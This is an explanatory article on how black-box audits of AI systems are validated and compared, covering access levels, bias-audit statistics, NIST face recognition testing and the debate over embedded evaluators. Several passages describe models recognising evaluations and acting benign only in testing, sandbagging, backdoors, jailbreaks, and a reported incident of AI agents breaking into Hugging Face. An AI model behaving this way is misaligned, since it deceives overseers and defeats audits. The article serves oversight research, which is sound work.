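# Validation and Comparability of Black-Box Audits of AI Systems

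## What a black-box audit is and what it means to validate one

In a black-box audit, an auditor sends inputs to an AI system, records the outputs, and draws a conclusion from those outputs alone. Auditors use the method on narrow decision tools, such as software that screens job applicants, and on general-purpose language models, such as those behind chatbots. Other people then rely on the conclusion. For example, an employer may keep a hiring tool because one auditor found no sex bias in it, and a regulator may fine the employer because a second auditor found bias. Validating an audit method means showing, with evidence from outside the audit, that it detects what the auditor says it detects.

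### Audits, benchmarks and in-house tests

Definitions of an AI audit overlap but differ. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually of compliance with predefined standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from verification and evaluation. Verification confirms or refutes a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit can draw on both, and a qualified party carries it out to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

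These definitions each include a stated criterion and a finding for other people to rely on, but they differ on the access an auditor needs. The "frontier AI audits" that Brundage and colleagues propose for the most capable models require deep access to non-public information, so testing outputs alone would not qualify.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run on many systems to compare them. It produces a score but doesn't set a passing score. An auditor may well use a benchmark, but must also define what result would count as a failure and take responsibility for the verdict on a particular system.

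A developer's own testers usually see far more of the system than any outsider does, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and seldom share the results. Brundage and colleagues also point to a conflict of interest, since the company that judges whether a model is too risky to release is also competing to release it. New York City's law on hiring software, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, addresses this concern by defining a "bias audit" as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, and the city's rules disqualify anyone who helped to build, distribute or use the tool.

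### What the auditor can see

Suppose a bank screens job applicants with a vendor's program that reads a CV and answers "interview" or "reject". *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes four main kinds of access an auditor can have to such a system, three of them taken from security and software testing.

With black-box access, the auditor can only submit CVs and read the decisions. This is enough to count decisions by group, change a name on a CV and resubmit it, or search by trial and error for CVs that produce absurd results.

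Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability behind each decision. Two rejected applicants have the same outcome, but one may have scored 0.49 and the other 0.03. An auditor with access to the scores can see whether women cluster just below the cut-off.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given CV), and fine-tune it (train it further) to see what changes. An auditor of the hiring tool could look for an internal value that correlates with an applicant's sex even when the CV doesn't state it.

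Outside-the-box access covers material about how people built and used the system, such as training data, source code, documents and the vendor's own test results. From these the auditor might learn that the tool was trained on the bank's past hiring decisions, which reflected old prejudices. Outside-the-box access is a separate kind of access, not a higher level than white-box access, because an auditor could have every document and still be unable to submit a CV to the tool.

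Authors define these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" only for someone who has the logs, prompts and settings of a deployed system but none of the model's internals. By that definition, the bank itself has grey-box access to the tool it bought, whereas Casper and colleagues would classify most of the same material as outside-the-box.

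"Black-box" is also ambiguous for the many language models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts access as black-box even if the evaluator can read that reasoning, while Brundage and colleagues list such access under grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also separate access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed, since outside evaluators often lack enough of all three. Two outside teams, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers therefore learn little from the label "black-box" unless the auditor also states what else came with the access and how long it lasted. It remains disputed whether outputs alone can ever be enough for an audit.

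### Four questions that people run together

When someone asks whether an audit is "valid", they may have any of four things in mind.

One question in validating an audit is whether the method detects what it claims to detect. Answering it takes ground truth, a correct answer that the tester knows independently of the audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into two classes) on synthetic data, adjusting the training so that the classifiers treated two groups unequally to varying degrees. Because they could work out the true gap in how each classifier treated the groups, they could measure how far an auditor's estimate fell from it. This comparison isn't possible with a vendor's finished product, because the true gap is unknown.

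For language models, an earlier obstacle is often defining what counts as an instance of "deception," "safety," or whatever else the auditor wants to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) criticizes much of computer science for neither defining its concepts clearly nor gathering evidence that its tests measure them.

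An audit is reproducible if a second auditor, following the same method on the same system, would reach the same result within a stated error. A reproducible audit may still fail to detect the right thing, just as a bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy is wrong by the same amount every morning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks, which can return a steady score while covering too little of what they are supposed to measure. Brundage and colleagues use a narrower notion, inter-rater reliability, for how far different auditors agree when they have the same evidence. A second auditor who sends a new batch of CVs has new evidence, and can disagree with the first without either having made a mistake.

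Comparability concerns two systems. If one hiring tool shows a gap of 0.12 and a rival shows 0.05, a buyer can conclude that the rival is fairer only if the difference comes from the tools and not from the tests. If one auditor used applications for nursing jobs and the other used applications for engineering jobs, the comparison would not show which tool is fairer, even if both audits were sound and repeatable.

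Whether a regulator will rely on the finding is a separate question that depends on what the law requires. New York City's rule on the *Bias Audit* requires at least a selection rate and an impact ratio for each category of applicant, and bars an employer from using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. An audit could satisfy the rule by supplying those figures while missing some other form of discrimination, and an otherwise excellent audit would fail if it omitted them. Official guidance on the remaining questions is still new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the US standards agency NIST sought comments until March 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

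### A small audit with numbers

An auditor sends the hiring tool 400 applications, 200 from men and 200 from women, with similar qualifications in both sets. The tool selects 112 of the men and 88 of the women for interview, so the selection rates are 0.56 and 0.44.

The demographic parity gap is the rate of favourable decisions in one group minus the rate in the other:

0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12

The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group:

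0.44 / 0.56 = 0.79

Someone has to set a limit before either number can determine a pass or fail. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes the usual formal version, in which the auditor fixes a tolerance and the system passes if its gap on the chosen inputs stays within it. With a tolerance of 0.05 this tool fails, and with 0.15 it passes. This calculation assumes the answers are honest, but a company might falsify them.

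The customary US limit for the ratio is 0.80, the "four-fifths rule", which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes as the country's dominant legal test for adverse impact. The tool falls just short of it. But the rule's legal basis has weakened. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines on employee selection rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency that enforces the Act in employment is close to dropping its decades-old hiring guidelines.

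The 400 applications are only a sample of those the tool might receive, and another 400 would have given somewhat different counts. The standard error expresses how large such chance differences typically are. For a rate p measured on n applications, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. When the two groups are independent samples, the variances add, and the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum:

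√(0.56 × 0.44 / 200 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 200) ≈ 0.05

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from roughly 0.02 to 0.22. If auditors repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true gap. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, connect black-box auditing to hypothesis testing, which assesses whether chance could plausibly explain a result. Here it probably could not, because the interval excludes zero. But the true gap might be too small to matter, or nearly double what the auditor measured.

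The 95% interval for the impact ratio, calculated on the logarithm of the ratio, runs from about 0.64 to 0.96, which includes the 0.80 limit. If the tool had selected 90 women instead of 88, the ratio would have been 0.804 and the tool would have passed. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits reproduce, puts a dagger beside any result whose interval contains the limit, to show that sampling alone leaves the verdict unsettled. This audit's result would get a dagger too. The audit provides decent evidence that the tool favours men, but it does not establish whether the tool breaks the four-fifths rule.

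Adding applications narrows the interval slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Sending 1,600 applications instead of 400 would halve the interval, to about 0.07 to 0.17. Estimating the gap to within 0.01 would take around 19,000 applications per group. An auditor who can query an automated tool freely might manage that, but one who depends on records of real people often cannot. One comparison by race in *Same Model, Different People* uses 43 hospital encounters in one group and 31 in the other. At rates near one half, groups of that size give a standard error of about 0.12, as large as the gap in the hiring example.

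The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the auditor had written 400 CVs unlike any the bank receives, the interval would not reveal the problem. If the auditor instead sends each CV twice and changes only the name, the answers come in pairs, so the interval needs a different formula. The result then measures the effect of the name rather than the gap across the bank's actual applicants.

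The interval also cannot show that demographic parity was the right measure. A common alternative, the equal opportunity difference, compares selection rates only among applicants who were suitable, and a tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Where such audits came from, and four positions on them

Tests of this kind spread in the 2010s, when researchers and journalists began to probe online platforms and commercial face-analysis software from outside. Verma and colleagues cite as an early example the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending in the US justice system, which reported racial bias against defendants. Audits matter more for general-purpose models because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, companies are building them into many critical sectors at once, so a single fault can appear in all of them. Goyal and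 colleagues trace the latest calls for independent audits to lawsuits over harm from chatbots and to a 2026 incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

There are four main positions on what black-box audits are worth. Cathy O'Neil, an algorithm auditor, argues in *Black box auditing is fine* (on her blog mathbabe, 2024) that outputs are enough, because an audit has to determine whether something is going wrong, not where or why. Casper and colleagues argue that outputs reveal too little, and that auditors also need a system's internals and development records to scrutinize it closely. Brundage and colleagues want common standards, accredited auditors and a body with the power to discipline them. Others argue that none of this secures accountability while the vendor controls the system, the access or the test. They can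 point to the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

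## The case that testing outputs is enough

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, mostly tools that make decisions about people, defends black-box audits by arguing that an auditor's job is to find harm, not its cause. In a mathbabe post arguing against Casper and colleagues' list of black-box limits, she uses the health company Optum as an example. If its software treats Black patients badly, the auditor should establish that it does, and whoever repairs the software should work out why and fix it. She also doubts that an auditor could learn much more, since even the people who code these systems don't really understand them.

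### Real records, many tests, no repairs

O'Neil collects all the historical data she can get, whether companies cooperate or a regulator compels them, and looks at how the system treated actual people. Because she does not rely on invented inputs, such as the 400 CVs in the hiring example, she avoids the risk of testing a bank's tool on CVs unlike any it receives.

One reader replied under the post that historical data have their own ambiguities and confounds, which seems right. Suppose the men who applied to the bank had more experience on average than the women. A gap in selection rates might then come from the difference in experience or from how the tool treats sex, and the records will not always show which. An auditor can separate the two causes by sending the same CV twice under different names, so an audit that must also decide whether a gap is justified will need some invented inputs.

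She does not accept a single test either, and wants the system to pass a battery of them consistently. In the comments she adds that even someone who understands a system must keep monitoring it because "things change in weird ways". A hiring tool that passed in January could fail in June because the vendor updated it, or because the bank started recruiting for different jobs. An auditor who studied the tool's weights closely in January would not have predicted either change. Test results also become outdated, but an auditor can easily rerun a test.

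A battery of tests is more likely than a single test to produce a false alarm. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a perfectly fair system, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the system will fail at least one about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The auditor therefore has to decide beforehand how many failures, and how large, count against the system.

O'Neil's last argument is that an auditor who also sells repairs has an incentive to find problems, or to find only the ones they can fix. That is a good reason to keep the two jobs apart, but a weaker reason to limit what an auditor sees, because someone could inspect a model's weights and still turn down the repair work.

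### Practical advantages

Testing outputs also avoids much negotiation. Anyone with an account can question a public chatbot without asking the developer, and the vendor does not have to disclose its code, weights or training data. Because the auditor needs only inputs and outputs, the same test works on a neural network, a list of handwritten rules or a committee of human recruiters, who may be the fairest standard of comparison for a hiring tool.

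These advantages are hard to combine, though. Outsiders can test without permission only where the public can reach the system, and few can send 400 CVs to a bank's internal software. The company holds the historical records that O'Neil prefers, so she needs a willing client or a regulator to obtain them. An auditor working without permission must mostly use invented inputs.

### The US government's face recognition tests

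The strongest working example of this position comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested face recognition software since 2002. The programme is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, and a sister programme covers related tasks such as estimating age. NIST tests one-to-one verification, in which the software measures how similar the faces in two photos are, as at a passport gate. It also tests one-to-many identification, in which the software searches for one face in a stored collection, called a gallery, as when police look for a suspect among mugshots.

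NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, the video track, is free and open to developers anywhere. A developer signs a participation agreement, wraps its software in an interface that NIST publishes, runs it through a validation package, encrypts the result and sends NIST a link.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) calls the face recognition software that NIST tests a "black-box recognition engine". The software arrives already trained, and NIST runs it on its own computers. Staff first check that it gives the same outputs there as it gave the developer, then time it, run the full evaluation and publish the results. They update the report whenever they finish evaluating a new algorithm, so that readers can compare that algorithm with earlier ones.

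Several rules stop developers from gaming the test. NIST supplies no training images, and the software may not adapt to the images it processes. It may not contact any server, and if it tries, NIST halts all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. Developers may submit only once every four months, partly to slow down tuning, since even a developer who never sees the test images could learn from frequent scores which changes help on that set. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) contrasts NIST's hidden images with settings where a developer can adjust an algorithm repeatedly until it runs smoothly on one database. The four-month limit was still in force when NIST last updated its *Face Technology Evaluations* page (2016), in April 2025. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports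 that, since October 2026, newcomers to the one-to-many test must first reach a minimum accuracy in the one-to-one test.

### What NIST measures

For each search, the software gives every candidate a similarity score, and a threshold determines which scores count as a match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides from December 2025, defines the two error rates for one-to-many searches:

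miss rate = searches that do not return the right person at or above the threshold / all searches for people who are in the gallery

false alarm rate = searches that return anyone at or above the threshold / all searches for people who are not in the gallery

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. Developers choose their own scales, so one product's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000. Applying the same threshold to both would be meaningless. Evaluators can instead set each algorithm's threshold to produce the same rate of false matches, then compare the misses. For police work, where a person reviews the candidates, NIST can do without a threshold and count how often the right face comes first.

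Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, an undated vendor page, gives NIST's figures for a gallery of 12 million mugshots. With the false alarm rate set at 0.3%, the best algorithm had a miss rate of 0.12%. That is 12 misses in 10,000 searches for people in the gallery, and 30 false alarms in 10,000 searches for people not in it. Neurotechnology's own algorithm missed 0.65%, more than five times as many. Yet when NIST counted only whether the right face came first, the two had similar miss rates, at 0.13% and 0.10%. An airport with automatic gates should therefore care which of the two it uses, though a police force with human reviewers might reasonably accept either.

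In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, announced that it had placed first in the 12-million test and made more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photos to border photos. Singal (2026) reported the same month, in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, that the gaps between vendors were narrowing. By March 2026 the one-to-one test included more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, and the algorithm ranked 112th on border photos failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million.

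Testing of this kind also kept working when the technology changed. NIST found that 5% of searches failed in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, by which time the leading developers had all moved to convolutional neural networks, programs that learn visual features from examples. Testers measured the improvement without inspecting anyone's software, which is good evidence that one test can serve systems built in different ways.

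NIST's work on demographic differences is closer still to O'Neil's argument. In 2019 NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images, and found that the accuracy of most of them differed between demographic groups. In one example from the 2025 slides, an algorithm's false alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times its rate for East European women, while another algorithm kept every group within three times that baseline. So a buyer can learn that a product has a serious and avoidable problem without knowing its internals. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* suggests that too few images of a group in the training data can raise false matches, and that poor lighting of dark skin can raise misses, but outputs alone will not usually show which explanation fits a given product. In September 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent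 demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the differences remained.

### Who relies on the results

NIST designed the tests to help the US government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to use face recognition. According to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, a NIST evaluation is now "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and is sometimes explicitly required.

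Vendors also put the results to uses that NIST did not intend. IDEMIA Public Security says its fairness ranking lets customers be confident that they comply with "the most demanding AI regulations in the world". NIST measures error rates, not legal compliance, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) disclaims any endorsement of the products it names. NIST also warns that the false alarm figures don't carry over to another gallery, because they depend partly on how many people from each group are in it. A group with more faces in the gallery offers more chances for a false match.

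The algorithm NIST tests is also only part of the system a customer runs. Developers send NIST the core recognition software, sometimes a prototype, without the cameras, staff and procedures that surround it in use. NIST checks that the software behaves as it did for the developer, but this does not establish that customers receive the same version. The slides mention the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. O'Neil's historical records could expose a failure like that, and a laboratory test of the algorithm might well miss it. But a shop's records seldom include the true identity of everyone the system flagged, which NIST has for its tests, so a buyer would want both kinds of evidence.

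### Which conditions hold for general-purpose models

Face recognition suits this kind of test unusually well because the task is fixed and each question has a correct answer, since two photos either show the same person or they don't. Even so, NIST had to improve the labels it scored against. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), measured miss rates fell substantially when the testers switched to mugshots with more reliable identity labels. NIST (2021) later removed faulty images, including tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts, and every algorithm's miss rate fell. When the best product misses 12 people in 10,000, a few wrong labels can account for much of its measured miss rate.

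The tests also need a laboratory that keeps the images secret and sells no product of its own, which makes everyone dependent on one institution. NIST paused its face and iris tests in 2025 for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. Its one-to-many fingerprint test had lapsed for 13 years before Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reported its return. Researchers cited in Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* also objected that the people in the secret photos had not consented.

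Hiring software meets only some of these conditions. The task is reasonably fixed, and an auditor can calculate a gap in selection rates without knowing any correct answers. But the auditor will find it much harder to tell whether the tool rejected good candidates, because the people it turned away never did the job.

NIST's method fits general-purpose language models less well, because users ask them for almost anything and no single task could represent all their uses. A laboratory could copy much of the method for tasks with checkable answers, such as doing arithmetic or writing code that can be run. It has no comparable answer key for whether a model gives sound advice to someone in distress or deceives its users.

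A public laboratory could write secret questions for language models but would struggle to keep them secret, because auditors usually reach a commercial model through the developer's servers, where the developer can record every question. NIST forbids face recognition software to connect to its developer's servers. To get the same protection, the laboratory would have to run a copy of the model supplied by the developer, as face recognition vendors supply theirs, or test only models whose weights are public. The developer could also change the hosted version the day after the test, so the laboratory would need to keep testing, much as O'Neil recommends.

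Her preference for real records is harder to apply to chatbots. An auditor can count a hiring tool's recorded decisions by group, but a chatbot's records are private conversations, and somebody would have to read them and judge which answers did harm before counting anything.

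## The case that auditors need more than outputs

The current argument over access began when Stephen Casper and 20 co-authors presented their paper on black-box audits at a 2024 conference on fairness and accountability. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading language models had relied on outputs and a few documents, and Casper and colleagues feared that regulators would write this practice into their rules. Google had already lobbied the European Union in 2021, claiming that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs.

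The paper does not call output tests useless, and it says that even the deeper access it recommends does not guarantee a rigorous audit. Both sides have an interest in the outcome of the debate. O'Neil sells black-box audits, and three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests language models and wants deeper access to them.

### Inputs that nobody tried

An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors therefore miss failures that ordinary test sets don't cover. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safety training, and backdoors, where a rare trigger in the input sets off behaviour that someone planted during training.

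O'Neil replies that she uses all the historical records she can get instead of guessing. For a hiring tool this mostly works. Next month's applicants will probably resemble last month's, and with 10,000 applicants on record, a large gap in selection rates will show up even if the auditor has no theory about its cause. But the records won't show how the tool would handle a trick that no applicant has tried yet, such as hidden text in a CV that instructs the software to recommend the applicant.

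The reply is much weaker for a general-purpose model. A new model has no records when its developer must decide whether to release it. The worst failures may also come from a handful of people looking for them, so millions of ordinary conversations could contain none.

An input that makes the system fail proves that the failure exists, but no number of harmless answers rules out failures on untested inputs. If an auditor tries 3,000 prompts and six produce dangerous answers, at least six dangerous prompts exist, and there may be many more. If none do, the lower bound is zero, the same as before the audit. Casper and colleagues state more generally that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions.

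With a suitable assumption, a clean result becomes more useful. Suppose the auditor drew the 3,000 prompts at random from real use. If a fraction p of such prompts causes failures, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 ordinary prompts cause a failure. On a service that answers 100 million prompts a day, that still leaves room for nearly 100,000 failures a day. The figure also applies only to prompts like the sampled ones, and someone who writes prompts in order to break the system is not sampling at random.

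### Filters, and passing for the wrong reason

A chatbot is often a language model plus separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. An outsider who sees only the combined result can't tell whether the model is harmless or the filters are hiding a dangerous one. This matters if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, because people can then use the model without the filters, and the audit no longer describes what they are using. O'Neil grants that outsiders can't make this distinction but doesn't count it as a flaw. She is right about hiring tools, because an applicant has lost the interview whether a keyword filter or the scoring model rejected her.

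Auditors don't need white-box access to solve this problem. Charnock and colleagues list things a developer can provide while the model stays a black box, including access with the filters switched off and a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* gives a good reason for wanting these: if evaluators with more freedom than users still fail to draw out a dangerous ability, users are less likely to succeed.

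Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results can mislead, because a system may pass a simple test for discrimination while reasoning in a biased way. (A developer who knows the test cases can also change the system's answers to those cases alone.) O'Neil says the reasoning doesn't matter as long as the system *consistently* passes. Suppose the hiring tool rejects everyone with a two-year career gap, but passes the test because men and women had such gaps equally often in last year's records. If more women returning from parental leave apply this year, the tool will start to fail, and an auditor who knew the rule could have predicted that. O'Neil would catch the change by monitoring, but only after the tool had turned some of those women away. This harms those women, but the employer can find them and reconsider their applications, so O'Neil's reply holds up reasonably well for hiring.

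With language models, consistent passes are weaker evidence because a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warned that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear benign in testing and act differently after release. Adding tests doesn't help much if the model can recognise all of them. Monitoring real use would still help with recurring, reversible harms, but not with a single catastrophic act.

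Outputs can help here if they include the model's written reasoning. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, much of what researchers know about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) comes from reading that reasoning.

### Explanations and repairs

An auditor without inside access tries to explain a decision by changing parts of the input and watching the output. If an applicant's score rises when the auditor deletes her postcode, the postcode seems to have counted against her. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that these methods often misidentify causes, and that language models explain their own answers in ways that do not reflect how they reached those answers. O'Neil agrees, and adds that explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense".

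This reply is weaker for the hiring tool than her others. An auditor can establish a gap between groups without explaining it. But a person harmed by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation, as in the European Union, and a table of selection rates doesn't show why the tool rejected them. With a general-purpose model, the auditor often needs an explanation to interpret the test. If a model doesn't produce instructions for growing a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge or it may be refusing. Charnock and colleagues note that the model's written reasoning can help distinguish the two.

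The remaining complaint is that outputs are of little use for repairing a system. The main remedy they allow is further training on the examples the system got wrong, which may hide the fault without removing it. O'Neil's view that repairs are not the auditor's job seems right for both kinds of system, since the vendor or developer already has access to the internals.

Her answer is less convincing when a developer asks an auditor to confirm an announced repair. Casper and colleagues point to studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An auditor who could only query the model might have seen polite refusals and no sign of how shallow the training was. For a hiring tool, though, rerunning the test on fresh records would usually be enough to confirm the repair.

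### What each kind of access permits

Casper and colleagues set out which techniques each kind of access makes possible. In simplified form:

| What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Test sets, hand-written attacks, trial-and-error searches, attacks developed on a different model |
| Output probabilities | Searches guided by how close the system came to another answer |
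| Gradients | Attacks calculated directly from the model |
| Weights and activations | Attacks on internal values, study of the model's mechanisms |
| Fine-tuning | Searches for abilities that training has suppressed |
| Documents, code and data | Checks on data and methods, tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own testing |

A gradient measures how strongly a small change to each part of an input would alter the output. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate the whole gradient in one backward pass. Without the weights, an auditor who sees a numerical score can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time. This takes about 40,000 queries for a greyscale photo of 200 by 200 pixels, and an attack usually needs many such estimates. Casper and colleagues therefore describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones.

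The advantage of white-box access is less clear for language models, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Some of the most effective attacks on these models use prompts written by people, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Other successful attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts that researchers had computed on an open model. A black-box auditor can therefore get some of the benefit of white-box methods by using an open model. But white-box methods find different failures, including ones triggered by prompts that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to type.

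An auditor with access to a model's internals can also alter its activations directly, which may expose a backdoor without the auditor having to guess its trigger. But the altered activations may not correspond to any text a user could enter, so the auditor may find a failure that never occurs in practice.

Studying the mechanism could in principle provide evidence that a failure is absent, which queries cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal values whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to that fact. But a capable language model will probably represent something the user stated so plainly, and finding that representation doesn't show that the model uses it to pander. Casper and colleagues admit that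 the thorough analyses they cite covered simple tasks, and that scaling them up was an open challenge.

Development records also help auditors find problems and decide what to test. If a narrow group of people rated the answers used in training, the auditor has a clue about which biases to test for. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who has the developer's own test results can concentrate on what the developer didn't test. Records can also show what a company knew and why it made a decision. This matters for accountability, and outputs rarely reveal it.

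None of this makes more access equally valuable everywhere: Goyal and colleagues found in experiments that its value depends heavily on the audit task.

### Giving access without giving away the model

Developers worry that auditors could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues' main technical answer is an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the developer's servers and returns the results. They call this "de facto white-box" access and say it allows every white-box technique except copying the weights. In one version, the auditor develops the analysis with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submits it to run on the real ones.

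Keeping the weights on the server doesn't fully protect them. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies a list of input values x by a grid of weights W. An auditor who sees both x and the product Wx for enough different inputs can solve for W with linear algebra. If x has 1,000 values, 1,000 linearly independent inputs are enough. But sharing a small subset of the weights may do little harm, so someone has to judge each request individually. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to object to a request and have the objection adjudicated.

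Auditors who need unrestricted access can work in a secure environment at the developer's premises. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean rooms", isolated environments for examining sensitive material, and "clean teams", people who see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the task requires, and logs of which files an evaluator opened.

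Casper and colleagues take their legal safeguards from financial auditing, where contracts set out duties of confidentiality and US law restricts conflicts of interest. They argue that a company's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI developers regularly recruit from one another. The comparison is fair, but an evaluator who visits several competitors can also carry know-how between them, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether developers could enforce these duties on outsiders as effectively as on staff without outside legal support.

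### From access levels to embedded evaluators

By 2026 the debate was less about whether auditors ever need more access than about how much they need for a given model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for releases with a significant jump in capability.
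- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the results.

They link the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means and treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Their scheme is less demanding than the 2024 paper, because under it outputs and a little information may sometimes be enough. But Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that, in practice, black-box access was still typical of most third-party evaluations.

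The Hugging Face break-in strengthened the case for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs a model, which evaluators couldn't determine even with perfect access to the weights. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, which would give them a definite criterion to audit against.

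*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, signed by more than 100 people, including Casper. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for companies to let evaluators publish, with redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security. It treats embedding as a complement to broader outside access, not a replacement for it.

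Two developers have started giving outside evaluators access to more than outputs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish its results. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, but it can let evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months inside OpenAI to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls. Another team will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's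 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

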